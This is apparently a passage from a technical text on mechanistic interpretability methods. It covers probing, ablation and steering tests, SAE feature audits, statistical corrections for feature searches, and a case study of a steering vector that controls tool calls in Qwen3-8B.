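Tests of the same dimension often disagree. A dimension may track a concept closely even though removing the dimension doesn't change the agent's behaviour, or it may steer the agent well without responding to the concept at all. The combination of results helps narrow down the explanation. In the table, "yes" means the result clearly beat its baselines or random controls.

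| Tracks the concept | Ablation changes behaviour | Steering changes behaviour | Likely explanations | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The agent uses the dimension, but the label may name a confound or only one of several effects | Separate the concept from its confounds, and measure other behaviours |
| Yes | No | Yes | Another copy makes up for the loss, the unit is inactive when the concept is present, or steering works by an unusual route | Check when the unit is active, remove the whole axis and any copies, then swap in ordinary values |
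| Yes | Yes | No | The ablation did general damage, or the push used a poor direction, layer or prompt | Remove an unrelated concept for comparison, then steer along the difference in averages |
| Yes | No | No | The agent doesn't use the dimension, the probe is weak, or the tests could not have detected an effect | Train a new probe after the ablation, and run a positive control |
| No | Yes | Yes | The dimension affects the behaviour, but the label describes the wrong trigger | Write a new label from the effects, and look for inputs that activate the dimension |
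| No | No | Yes | The push created a state that the agent never reaches by itself | Repeat the test within the dimension's ordinary range |
| No | Yes | No | The ablation damaged the network | Try another replacement value and controls matched in variance |

If all three results are negative, there is no reason to keep the label.

### An audit with known features

Redundancy and self-repair can make an ablation appear to have no effect even when steering works, so researchers suppress suspected copies together, as with the three Qwen features. The unit may also have been at zero already, in which case ablating it changes nothing.

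*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, July 2026), an audit of SAEs, measured how often this happens in a toy network with known features. The network compresses 32 input features x into 8 activations, h = Wx, and reconstructs the inputs as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Each input is zero 95 per cent of the time, and training gives some features more weight than others. The network learned to represent the 22 most heavily weighted features and dropped the other ten. Each feature's true direction can be read from W.

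Bal trained two SAEs on h, each with 128 entries. One kept the 4 largest coefficients on each input and worked well. The other kept 13 and was deliberately poor. For each of the 22 features, Bal found the entry whose decoder direction had the highest absolute cosine with the true direction, and counted the feature as recovered if that value was at least 0.90.

Bal then presented each feature alone, set the matching entry's coefficient to zero, and calculated

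ablation specificity = fall in the feature's own output / average absolute change in the other outputs.

If a feature's output falls by 0.5 and the others change by 0.005 on average, the specificity is 100. A value near 1 means the ablation affected the feature no more than anything else. A value of zero is ambiguous because the entry may have little effect or may already have been inactive. Bal therefore also recorded how often the entry was active when the feature was present.

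The median specificity was 168.8 in the good SAE and exactly 0 in the degraded one. In the degraded SAE, 17 of the 22 matching entries were never active on any of 500 inputs containing their feature. In the good SAE, 2 of the 22 were also never active, although both had cosines above 0.9999.

The paper's summary describes the 17 as features that passed the recovery standard, but its detailed results show that only one did, with a cosine of 0.92. The other 16 entries were just the nearest available matches, so it is less surprising that they stayed inactive. Bal later retrained both SAEs with settings that make the results repeatable. The degraded SAE then recovered 18 features, 3 of which had inactive entries, while the good SAE again had 2 inactive entries among 22. This comparison is fairer, and its gap is much smaller (17 against 9 per cent). In earlier runs, degraded SAEs had recovered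 only 11 per cent of the features on average, so the counts depend heavily on the training run.

Bal also checked a published SAE for GPT-2 Small, using 83 concepts with eight positive and eight negative prompts each. The true directions in GPT-2 Small are unknown, so Bal used the difference between average activations instead and lowered the required cosine to 0.5. Seven concepts had a match, and one of the matching entries was never active. With so few cases, the true rate of inactive matches could be anywhere from under 1 to about 58 per cent. The toy percentages do not apply to large models, and Bal warns against comparing them even with the GPT-2 figure. The audit still shows that an entry can match a feature's direction almost perfectly and never respond to the feature.

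### Two features on one axis

Geometry explains the good SAE's two failures. In the toy network, features 1 and 8 point in almost exactly opposite directions (cosine −0.9998). Networks can save space this way when two features rarely occur together. The same SAE entry was the best match for both features, but it was active only for feature 1.

A one-dimensional version shows how this works. Suppose the delivery robot stores two hazards in a single activation,

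h = x₁ − x₂,

where x₁ is 1 if there is a ladder ahead and x₂ is 1 if there is a puddle. The robot swerves when h is positive and slows down when h is negative. A unit u = ReLU(h) reads this axis, and ablating the unit subtracts its value from h.

| Situation | h | u | Normal response | h after ablating u | Response after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder | 1 | 1 | Swerves | 0 | None |
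| Puddle | −1 | 0 | Slows down | −1 | Slows down |
| Clear path | 0 | 0 | None | 0 | None |

The unit lies exactly on the puddle's axis, so a researcher who ignores the sign might label it "puddle". But it would be useless for detecting puddles, because its value is 0 both for a puddle and for a clear path. Ablating it when there is a puddle also has no effect. The unit's direction still works for steering, because pushing the axis to −1 on a clear path slows the robot exactly as a puddle would.

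The toy network behaved the same way. Ablating the shared entry had no effect on feature 8, but giving it a negative coefficient raised feature 8's output with a specificity of 310. Across both SAEs, Bal found five such cases, with steering specificities between 143 and 310, compared with a median of 37.7 for the good SAE.

These failures come from the unit, not the axis. A monitor that read h directly would detect the puddle, and projecting out the whole axis would stop the robot from slowing down. SAE coefficients can't be negative, so an SAE that reconstructs the puddle case must use other entries to do it. Restricting the search to entries that point the same way as the feature might find one that is active when it should be. Checking how often an entry is active takes one run of the encoder, so it makes sense to do this before any ablation.

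### Good detectors that steer badly

A probe can also detect a concept accurately but steer poorly, because the best direction for detection may not be the best one for steering. Suppose one activation is a = c + n, where c is 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, and n depends only on the statement's length. A second activation is b = n. Then a − b = c, so the direction (1, −1) detects truth by cancelling the effect of length. But making a false statement true without changing its length moves the activations by (1, 0). Steering along the probe's direction would also lower b, as if the statement's length had changed.

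Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions between these two extremes,

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

where Δμ is the difference between the two classes' average activations, Σ describes how activations vary within each class, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction that corrects for this variation, as (1, −1) does in the example. A large λ gives almost exactly Δμ. They compared the directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount, so no direction could win simply by disturbing the model more.

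Researchers tested truthfulness and sentiment at ten layers in each of three models. In 59 of the 60 combinations, the directions that steered best were closer to the difference in averages than the best probe was. The researchers calculated the probes from a formula, so the result may differ for probes trained in other ways. Still, it means that failing to steer a model with a probe's weights is weak evidence that the model does not use the concept. A fairer test steers with the difference in averages, at a strength that produces the same side effect as the probe's weights.

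SAE features show a similar division. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave each feature two scores, both based on the 20 tokens that its decoder direction most directly promotes. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are among these 20. The output score measures how much more probable the 20 tokens become when the researchers amplify the feature after a neutral phrase.

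In two Gemma 2 models, features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and few features scored highly on both. One early feature was active on the word "primary" but didn't steer the model towards it. It made the model repeat "school" at high strength, as if the previous word had been "primary". A later feature steered the model towards writing about hair, although its input score was 0.

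Discarding features with low output scores raised SAEs' results on the AxBench steering benchmark from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another. So when a feature detects a concept but doesn't steer, and the concept has characteristic words, the output score is a useful next test that takes little compute.

### AI agents choosing features

*SAESCIENTIST-BENCH* (Tan, He and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether AI agents could find good features in sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An agent received a concept, such as Portuguese text or tax filing, wrote test sentences to see which of an SAE's 131,072 features responded, and then submitted one feature. The researchers ran ten agents on 20 tasks and compared their choices with features chosen by experts.

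| Measure (maximum 100) | Best agent | Expert features |
|---|---|---|
| Separating target texts from other texts | 92.9 (Kimi K3) | 98.9 |
| Steering towards the concept | 31.5 (Grok 4.6) | 57.8 |

The steering score is how much steering increases the concept's presence, as judged by GPT-4o, over unsteered output or output steered in a random direction, whichever is higher. The best agent reached 94 per cent of the experts' score for separation but only 54 per cent for steering. The agents' tool reported activations but not the effects of steering, so they could only choose features by what activated them. The gap shows that this is an unreliable way to choose features for steering.

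Individual tasks are harder to interpret. In the Portuguese task, features from four agents had no steering effect on any of six example prompts, but they were also poor detectors. Three did not activate on a Portuguese passage about rain, and the fourth was more active on an English control sentence than on its Portuguese translation. GPT-5.6 Sol's feature separated the texts perfectly and steered slightly better than the experts' feature (88.8 against 85.0), although its activations were much weaker. The strength of a feature's response to a concept is therefore also a poor guide to how well it steers.

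A feature can have a high steering score even when steering damages the output. One feature for property advertisements scored 94, but 52.5 per cent of its outputs were broken or severely repetitive. Tan and colleagues recorded such damage separately and did not subtract it from the score.

### One feature, several effects

Even when a feature passes all three tests, its label may describe only part of what it does. Mueller, Lee and colleagues studied this in *From Isolation to Entanglement* (ACL 2026), using generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Most features were informative about only one concept, though each concept was spread over about ten features.

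The researchers then steered with the feature that correlated most strongly with each concept value, such as "past tense" or "positive sentiment". They set it to five times its highest normal activation and used probes on the model's final layer to measure the change in every concept. They defined

selectivity = change in the target / sum of the changes in the other concepts,

counting all changes as positive. With standard SAEs, average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.31, so the side effects added up to three or four times the intended effect. That sum covers several concept values, so the effect on any one of them was usually smaller than the effect on the target. The best features were much more selective than the average.

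Mueller and colleagues found that the effects of steering with two features added almost exactly, so interactions between features did not explain the side effects. Suppose feature A raises the past-tense score by 2 and the positive-sentiment score by 1, while feature B raises positive sentiment by 2. If steering with both raises positive sentiment by 3, the effects add, but A still changes two concepts. Showing that two features don't interact therefore doesn't show that either is specific to its label.

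The side effects may not be typical in size, because the steering pushed features far beyond their usual values. The researchers also measured the effects with probes rather than in generated text. But the results are a good reason to test whether a steering direction also affects several other concepts, especially if a developer plans to use it for control.

### Readable thoughts that the model may not need

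Latent reasoning models work through a problem in a series of internal vectors, called latent thoughts, instead of writing out their reasoning. Earlier researchers had found apparent signs of reasoning in these vectors. When a model called Coconut searched for a route through a graph, its latent thoughts seemed to represent several possible routes and gradually narrow to the right one. Researchers could also read intermediate results in arithmetic problems from the latent thoughts of another model, CODI.

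In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (June 2026), Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues looked for the same patterns in control models. One control used fixed, learned tokens in place of Coconut's thoughts, so it could not pass each thought on to the next step. It showed the same route-finding pattern as Coconut, and its intermediate results in arithmetic were readable more often than CODI's. The researchers then removed the thoughts from each model and measured its accuracy.

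| Model | Graph task, with thoughts (%) | Without (%) | Arithmetic, with thoughts (%) | Without (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Control with fixed tokens | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| Coconut with training stages mixed | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |

Coconut's route-finding pattern was readable, but the model solved the graph task almost as well without its thoughts. In arithmetic, Coconut lost most of its accuracy without them. The version with mixed training stages did better at arithmetic without its thoughts than with them, so the thoughts affected its answers but did not improve its accuracy.

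The researchers also identified which directions within the thoughts the models' errors were most sensitive to. On the graph task, removing these directions did no harm, but strongly amplifying them changed Coconut's answers more often than strongly amplifying random directions did. The researchers conclude that thoughts can have varying degrees of influence and are not simply used or unused.

That conclusion goes further than the graph result supports. Amplifying the directions by up to 100 times showed that the thoughts can affect the answer, but not that they normally do. Copying thoughts from one graph problem into a run on another did nothing to restore the first problem's answer. In arithmetic, ablation was more informative than amplification, because removing the sensitive directions lowered accuracy and removing random ones did not, while amplifying either changed answers at similar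 rates. The models were small and used only six thoughts, so larger models may depend on their thoughts differently.

### When an intervention finds nothing

A probe's score can be statistically significant even when the probe is too weak for an intervention to have a measurable effect. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports ablations in three models. Ablating directions with probe scores of 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect on behaviour, although the weaker probe had clearly beaten a shuffled-label test. Ablating a direction that scored 0.778 made the model change its answers less often, by 4.8 percentage points. Three models are too few to establish a general threshold, but a null result from a weak probe is little evidence that the labelled dimension doesn't drive behaviour.

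The behaviour may also have no room to change in one direction. In one experiment in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, a probe could read the truth perfectly, but the model gave truthful answers in none of 1,000 trials, with or without steering. Because the rate was already zero, steering could have revealed an increase in truthful answers but not a decrease.

Another possibility is that the researchers steered at the wrong layer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that probes could read five kinds of fact from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, but steering there had no effect. The directions that separated the facts did not align with the model's output until later layers, where steering worked.

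When an ablation changes behaviour but steering fails, the ablation may have damaged other computation that the task requires. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) studied a signal associated with failures on medical questions. Erasing the signal lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, but 88 per cent of it overlapped with computation that the task required. The erasure probably damaged that computation, so the drop in accuracy does not establish that the model used the signal.

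Finally, researchers may be looking for the wrong effect. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) steered seven models along directions that detect false answers, and corrected none of the errors at any of six steering strengths. A dimension that detects a probable error need not contain the right answer, so its label gives more reason to expect hesitation than correction. Sadeghi and Becker found this pattern when they steered three models towards "unknown" on factual questions. Steering made the models decline to answer 18 to 44 percentage points more often when their wrong answers varied between attempts, but only 2 to 5 points more often when they kept repeating the same wrong answer. It rarely produced the right answer, even for questions that the model had sometimes answered correctly.

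## Checking that the effect was not picked by luck and holds in new situations

A test can also come out positive by luck. That is unlikely when a researcher tests one dimension chosen in advance, but most labelled dimensions come from a search. Suppose a researcher compares how active an SAE's 16,384 features are in honest and deceptive answers, and counts a feature as a hit if chance alone would produce a difference at least that large 1 per cent of the time. If none of the features is related to deception, the search will produce about 16,384 × 0.01 ≈ 164 hits.

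False hits can also outnumber real ones. If 100 features really differ and the test finds 80 of them, the other 16,284 features add about 163 false hits, so about two thirds of the hits are false.

### Correcting for the search

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. Each feature would then need a p-value below 0.01/16,384, or about 0.0000006. This keeps the chance of even one false hit below 1 per cent, but it misses many weaker real differences.

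The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false hits among all hits. It starts from each feature's p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. The procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and keeps the first k, where k is the largest number that satisfies

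p₍ₖ₎ ≤ kq/m

and q is the target rate. Suppose five features have p-values of 0.003, 0.018, 0.049, 0.09 and 0.7, and the target is 0.1. The limits are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.1, so the procedure keeps the first three features. Bonferroni would keep two, and a researcher who made no correction would keep four.

*Generative modeling of intrinsically disordered protein regions by reinforcing sparse autoencoder features* (2026) applied this procedure to all 16,384 features of an SAE to find those that were active more often in one set of protein sequences than in another. It also discarded features that mostly peaked at the edges of regions cut out of longer proteins, because the cutting had probably caused those peaks. A correction for many tests can't catch such artefacts, because the difference between the sets is real even when the cutting caused it.

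### Why the best effect shrinks

The largest effect found in a search is usually an overestimate, even if the feature is real. Suppose 100 directions each reduce deception by exactly 5 percentage points, and each measurement has a standard error of 3 points. On average, the direction with the largest measured effect will appear to reduce deception by about 12.5 points. On new prompts, its measured effect will average 5 points.

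If the true effects also vary, some of the best direction's advantage is real. Let the true effects have mean μ and variance τ², and the measurement errors variance σ². If both follow a bell curve, the best estimate of the true effect behind a measured value x is

μ + (x − μ) × τ²/(τ² + σ²).

When τ and σ are equal, half of the apparent advantage disappears on new data.

Researchers usually guard against lucky selection by choosing a feature on one set of data and measuring its effect on another. They have to fix the layer, steering strength and label, as well as the feature, before they use the second set. The particle-physics study *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) calls a feature selected on the discovery data a "candidate". The feature becomes "validated" if it passes tests on held-out events and against matched controls, and "causal" only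 if it also passes intervention tests.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) used 60 per cent of its text to train SAEs on two small Pythia models, 20 per cent to label each feature with the next word most associated with its activity, and 20 per cent for ablations. At each of four model layers, it tested the 150 features with the strongest associations. An ablation supported a feature's label if it worsened the model's predictions of that word more than its predictions of other words, with a difference of over 1.96 standard errors.

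Of the 405 features with enough data, 45 per cent passed, compared with 0.5 per cent of the control features, which were about equally active. The 95 per cent interval for the difference is wide, from 29 to 58 percentage points, because many features shared a word and the researchers did not count those as independent evidence.

More than half of the labels failed the test, but the test also missed some real effects. The researchers checked it with directions that should have affected the chosen word. In the smaller model, the test detected 90 per cent of these. In the larger model, the directions often had the wrong effect, so failures there are hard to interpret. When the researchers activated features where they were normally inactive, the results supported 65 per cent of the labels.

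### Knockoff copies of features

Correlated features complicate the search further. If one feature tracks sentiment and a second tends to be active alongside it, the second will also correlate with sentiment, even if it adds no information. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addressed this with knockoffs, a statistical method that gives every feature a synthetic counterpart for comparison.

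A knockoff copy has the same average as its feature and the same correlations with all the other features. The researcher generates it from the features alone, without using the sentiment labels, so it can't contain any further information about sentiment. Enkhbayar took 4,096 sentences from film reviews and the 512 most active features of an SAE for Pythia-70M. The method then has three steps:

1. Train one classifier to predict sentiment from the 512 features and their 512 copies together.
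2. Score each feature by W = |β| − |β̃|, where β is the classifier's weight on the feature and β̃ its weight on the copy.
3. Keep the features with W ≥ t, where t is the smallest threshold for which (1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) is at most the target rate.

If a feature adds no information about sentiment beyond what the other features provide, the classifier is as likely to rely more on its copy as on the feature itself, so W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative scores therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are false. With a target of 10 per cent, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 features passed, so at most 11 features can have scored −0.158 or lower.

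The method limits the average share of false selections to 10 per cent over many repetitions, but the share in any one run can be higher. Enkhbayar therefore overstates the guarantee in writing that researchers can report that at most 10 per cent of the 129 are false. The guarantee also requires the copies to imitate the features accurately. Enkhbayar drew them from a bell-curve model, whereas SAE features are never negative and many are zero on most inputs. The results come from a single random seed, and new copies could have led to a different selection. A feature can also fail because its signal is weak, so the method does not support the paper's suggestion that the other 383 features are noise.

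Even a perfect knockoff test would show only that a feature is associated with sentiment after accounting for the other features. The test never changes the model or measures its behaviour, so the model could be using none of the 129 features, just as the bypass robot does not use z.

### What a discovery score can determine

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove a general version of this point for any score computed from recorded activations and outputs. Let F(x) be the model's output for activations x, and let ζ be a direction perpendicular to every difference between the recorded activations. A second model with output F(x) + ζ·(x − x₁), where x₁ is one of the recorded activations, gives the same output on every record. But when a researcher adds an edit v to the activations, the two models' outputs differ by v·ζ. If v is not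 entirely within the span of the recorded differences, this can be any number, depending on the choice of ζ. No statistic computed from the records can distinguish the two models, because their records are identical.

Researchers with access to the network can get around this limit by computing gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in each activation. Guo and colleagues multiplied each gradient by the planned edit to predict the edit's effect. They tested these predictions on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, choosing features on 7,063 prompts and evaluating them on 1,755 others. When ablating a single feature had any effect, the gradient predicted its direction correctly in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, compared with 17 to 35 per cent for linear probes.

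The probes' figures are below 50 per cent partly because of the scoring. The probes read only the last position in the prompt, and many features were active only at earlier positions. For those features the probe predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong. Another comparison avoids this problem by ablating sets of up to ten features on held-out prompts. The sets chosen by gradients had larger effects than those chosen by correlation in every combination of model and task. Gradients are less reliable for large edits, and their predictions failed for most features at five times the feature's maximum activation.

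A practical order is therefore to find candidates with discovery scores, shorten the list with gradients, and then measure the effect with actual interventions on new inputs.

### Intervals for intervention effects

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, explains how to put intervals on such measurements. The method applies to any score between 0 and 1, such as whether a swap produced the predicted action, averaged over a stated population of inputs and interventions. If a researcher fixes the number of tests n in advance, the true average lies within

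±√(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

of the measured one with probability at least 1 − δ. An interval of ±5 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence (δ = 0.05) therefore takes 738 tests.

The formula no longer holds if the researcher keeps checking the results and stops when they look convincing, because each check is another chance for a lucky fluctuation. Asiaee divides the error rate δ among all possible stopping points, allowing 6δ/(π²n²) at test n. These amounts add up to δ, so the intervals stay valid no matter when the researcher stops. After 2,000 tests the interval is ±7.0 points, compared with ±3.0 if the researcher had fixed the number of tests in advance.

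A second version gives narrower intervals when the scores vary little. For each possible average m, a hypothetical gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against m. If m is correct, the game is fair, and the gambler has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20 units. The interval excludes every m for which the gambler has reached 20 units. Asiaee used both versions on GPT-2 Small in a task that involves completing sentences with the correct one of two names. Restoring 13 attention heads in a disrupted run recovered 97.2 per cent of the normal behaviour on average. Establishing that the true average was at least 90 per cent took 102 tests with the betting version and 1,875 with the simpler version.

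When a researcher tests K components and reports the best, δ becomes δ/K. With the fixed-number formula, an interval of ±5 points for each of 16,384 features would take 2,679 tests per feature, or about 44 million in total. If a search that needs less computation first narrows the list to 20 features on separate data, confirming those takes 1,337 tests per feature, or fewer than 27,000 in total.

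Asiaee also recommends comparing two explanations on the same inputs and interventions, since the differences usually vary less than the separate scores. A labelled direction and its random control can be compared in the same way. But an interval only describes the population the researcher chose. In one experiment, a simplified network matched the original after 99 per cent of interventions when each unit was swapped with probability 0.1, but after only 69 per cent when the probability was 0.5. As Asiaee acknowledges, a precise interval doesn't show that the metric captures the right causal structure.

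### What to resample

The interval also depends on what the researcher counts as an independent case. Suppose the delivery robot makes 50 drives and records 200 moments in each. If any two moments in the same drive have a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the average is 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9 times what it would be for independent moments. The average of the 10,000 moments is then only about as precise as the average of 480 independent ones. The simplest solution is to bootstrap over drives. The researcher draws 50 drives at random with replacement, reruns the analysis, repeats both steps many times, and takes the middle 95 per cent of the results as the interval. Likewise, the 200 Sokoban levels in the steering experiment came from 25 originals, so the originals are the units to resample.

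If the researcher used the data to choose components, the bootstrap should repeat that choice on each resample. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, did this for circuits, the sets of connections that seem responsible for a behaviour. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. For example, two circuits of 20 connections that share 14 have an overlap of 14/26, or 0.54. Across three models and three tasks, the average overlap was 0.56 when they resampled the prompts, 0.79 with newly generated datasets and 0.80 with paraphrased prompts. They suggest at least 100 resamples, and tentatively propose an overlap of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. The choice of method mattered even more, and in one model, two versions of a method could produce circuits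 with almost no connections in common.

Researchers who make a claim about a kind of agent, and not just one network, should also retrain the agent from other random seeds. A claim about an SAE feature also raises the question of whether another dictionary trained on the same network would contain that feature. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with different seeds on one layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to the feature's own. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other SAEs, but most features reappeared in almost all of them or almost none.

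The unstable features had little effect on the model's predictions. They lay in a region of the activation space that recurred across SAEs, which suggests that each SAE had divided the same region differently. Such a region may be real even though the individual features, and therefore their labels, depend partly on chance.

Stability varies greatly with the SAE's settings. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Pythia-70M with three random seeds and measured how many features reappeared in both other SAEs. The share was 64 per cent with 64 features active at a time, 56 per cent with 128, and 3 per cent with 256, partly because most features at that last setting were rarely or never active. They could also use a single SAE to predict which of its features were stable, with an AUROC of 0.87. The best single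 predictor of stability was having other features that pointed in similar directions.

An SAE can score well on benchmarks without having stable features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, reconstruction was already close to the full-data result at 5 million tokens, but only 2 per cent of features had a strict match. That share rose to 29 per cent at 50 million tokens.

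A useful report includes the number of features, layers, intervention strengths and prompt wordings the researcher tried. It gives the effect on held-out data as a difference from the controls, with an uncertainty interval and the unit the researcher resampled to compute it. For an SAE feature, it also includes how often a newly trained dictionary contains a feature with the same effect.

### One verb and the decision to call a tool

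In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) tested a single direction in a wide range of new situations. They mainly studied Qwen3-8B, an open language model, in a mode where it answers without first writing out its reasoning. When the model calls a tool, its first token is a special marker, so that token shows whether it chose to call a tool or reply in text.

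An agent's prompt contains instructions, tool descriptions and a format template as well as the user's request, and any of these could affect whether the model calls a tool or replies in text. The researchers found that changing one verb in the request was often enough to change the outcome. The model called a file-writing tool when asked to "write" a function, but replied in text when asked to "discuss" the same function. They built 500 pairs of coding requests that differed only in this verb, using five action verbs and five analysis verbs, and kept only pairs that showed the expected contrast. They used 300 pairs to find the direction and held out the other 200.

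To locate the choice, the researchers patched activations from the action request into the analysis request, one layer and position at a time. Patching worked at the verb in early layers and at the last position of the prompt in later ones. At layer 24, patching the last position produced a tool call in all 200 held-out pairs. The researchers then averaged the difference between action and analysis activations at that layer and position over the 300 training pairs. Adding this vector made the model call a tool for every held-out analysis request, and subtracting it stopped the call for every held-out action request. With 200 successes out of 200, the 95 per cent interval for the success rate is about 98 to 100 per cent.

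The researchers had also used the held-out pairs to compare layers, so the pairs were not fully held out. But luck in choosing a layer can't explain so large an effect, and a separate set of 300 pairs gave the same result at layer 24 with a newly fitted vector. In that test, a random vector of the same length also led to tool calls for 18.7 per cent of analysis requests at layer 24, compared with at most 0.3 per cent at the three neighbouring layers. The test used only one random vector per layer, which is too few to show how random vectors typically affect tool calls.

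### The same vector in new situations

The researchers next applied the direction from the coding requests to other tasks. For web searches, database queries and emails, they used new verbs and tools and adjusted the vector's length for each kind of task. For the other tests, they used the original vector unchanged. The multi-turn test came from τ²-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations. The model had between 16 and 43 tools and a history of 5,385 to 15,690 tokens, and the researchers intervened when it next chose between calling a tool and writing text.

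| Situation | Effect measured | Tool-call vector (%) | Random vector (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, database and email requests | Calls induced | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Search, database and email requests | Calls suppressed | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Multi-turn conversations | Calls induced | 70.0 | 0.0 |
| Multi-turn conversations | Calls suppressed | 36.7 | 1.5 |
| Requests without a cue verb | Calls suppressed | 93.1 | Not reported |
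| The same, at 1.5 times the strength | Calls suppressed | 100.0 | 16.2 |

If each choice in the conversations is independent, the 95 per cent intervals are about 63 to 76 per cent for inducing calls and 30 to 44 per cent for suppressing them. The intervals would be wider if some choices came from the same conversation. The vector clearly transfers to these conversations, but it no longer controls every choice. The model still made most of the tool calls after the vector was subtracted, perhaps because the conversation history also led it to make them.

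The requests without a cue verb were questions and statements that implied a need for a tool, such as a question about whether something was true. The results on these requests are good evidence that the vector does more than represent the ten verbs. However, the researchers tested only suppression on them, and ran the random control only at the higher strength.

They repeated the study on six other models, fitting a new vector for each. All seven vectors worked on the paired requests, but they transferred unevenly to the conversations. There, the share of text replies that became tool calls ranged from 7.5 per cent in Qwen3.5-4B, even though its vector came from the same customer-service domain, to 92.0 per cent in Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. On requests without a cue verb, a random vector at 1.5 times the strength suppressed 73.8 per cent of Qwen3.5-9B's calls, so most of the suppression in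 that model could be a general effect of disturbing it.

### How much of the label the evidence supports

Gong and colleagues describe the vector as sufficient and necessary for the decision. Their test of necessity subtracts a fixed amount, which pushes the model towards a text reply instead of removing the information. Another of their experiments gives better evidence that the model normally uses this dimension. They replaced the MLP outputs in layers 20 to 23 during analysis requests with those from the matching action requests, which raised the tool-call rate from 3 to 95 per cent. Restoring only the original value along the tool-call direction at layer 24 then reduced the rate to 0, while restoring everything except that value gave a rate of 99.5 per cent.

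The researchers kept only pairs in which one request led to a call and the other did not, so the perfect scores show that the dimension controls the model's behaviour in clear cases. They don't show how the dimension affects borderline cases, or whether it accounts for the discarded requests. The conversations are more informative about ordinary use because the researchers did not construct them around a verb.

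The evidence suggests that the model makes a tool call mainly because nothing suppresses it, although the name also implies that the vector starts the call. With neutral verbs such as "handle", the model gave the tool-call marker an average probability of 0.85, and analysis verbs lowered it to 0.004. The researchers traced much of the difference to features that were more active for analysis requests and contributed in the opposite direction to the vector. Removing the contributions of five of these features raised the rate of tool calls for analysis requests from 3.0 to 25.5 per cent, while removing random features gave a rate of 2.5 per cent.

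The researchers measured only the first generated token throughout, so they did not check whether the model chose a suitable tool, filled in valid details or completed the task. A model could begin with text and call a tool afterwards, which this measure would count as no call. "Tendency to open with a tool call" is therefore a well-supported label for the dimension in Qwen3-8B. "Decision to call a tool" is a reasonable extension, but it needs evidence from complete replies. "Judgement that a tool is needed" would go too far, since Sun, Liu and colleagues found that models often call tools for tasks they can do without them.

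One of the study's controls could be used to test the label further. The request "review" led to a tool call 4 per cent of the time when the model had a tool for writing files, but 100 per cent of the time when it had one for submitting reviews. The verb stays the same while the choice changes, as in the off-diagonal cells of a crossed design. The researchers report only the rates of tool calls for these requests. If the dimension at layer 24 represents the choice, its value should be high with the review tool and low with the file tool, but if it represents the kind of verb, its value should be low with both.
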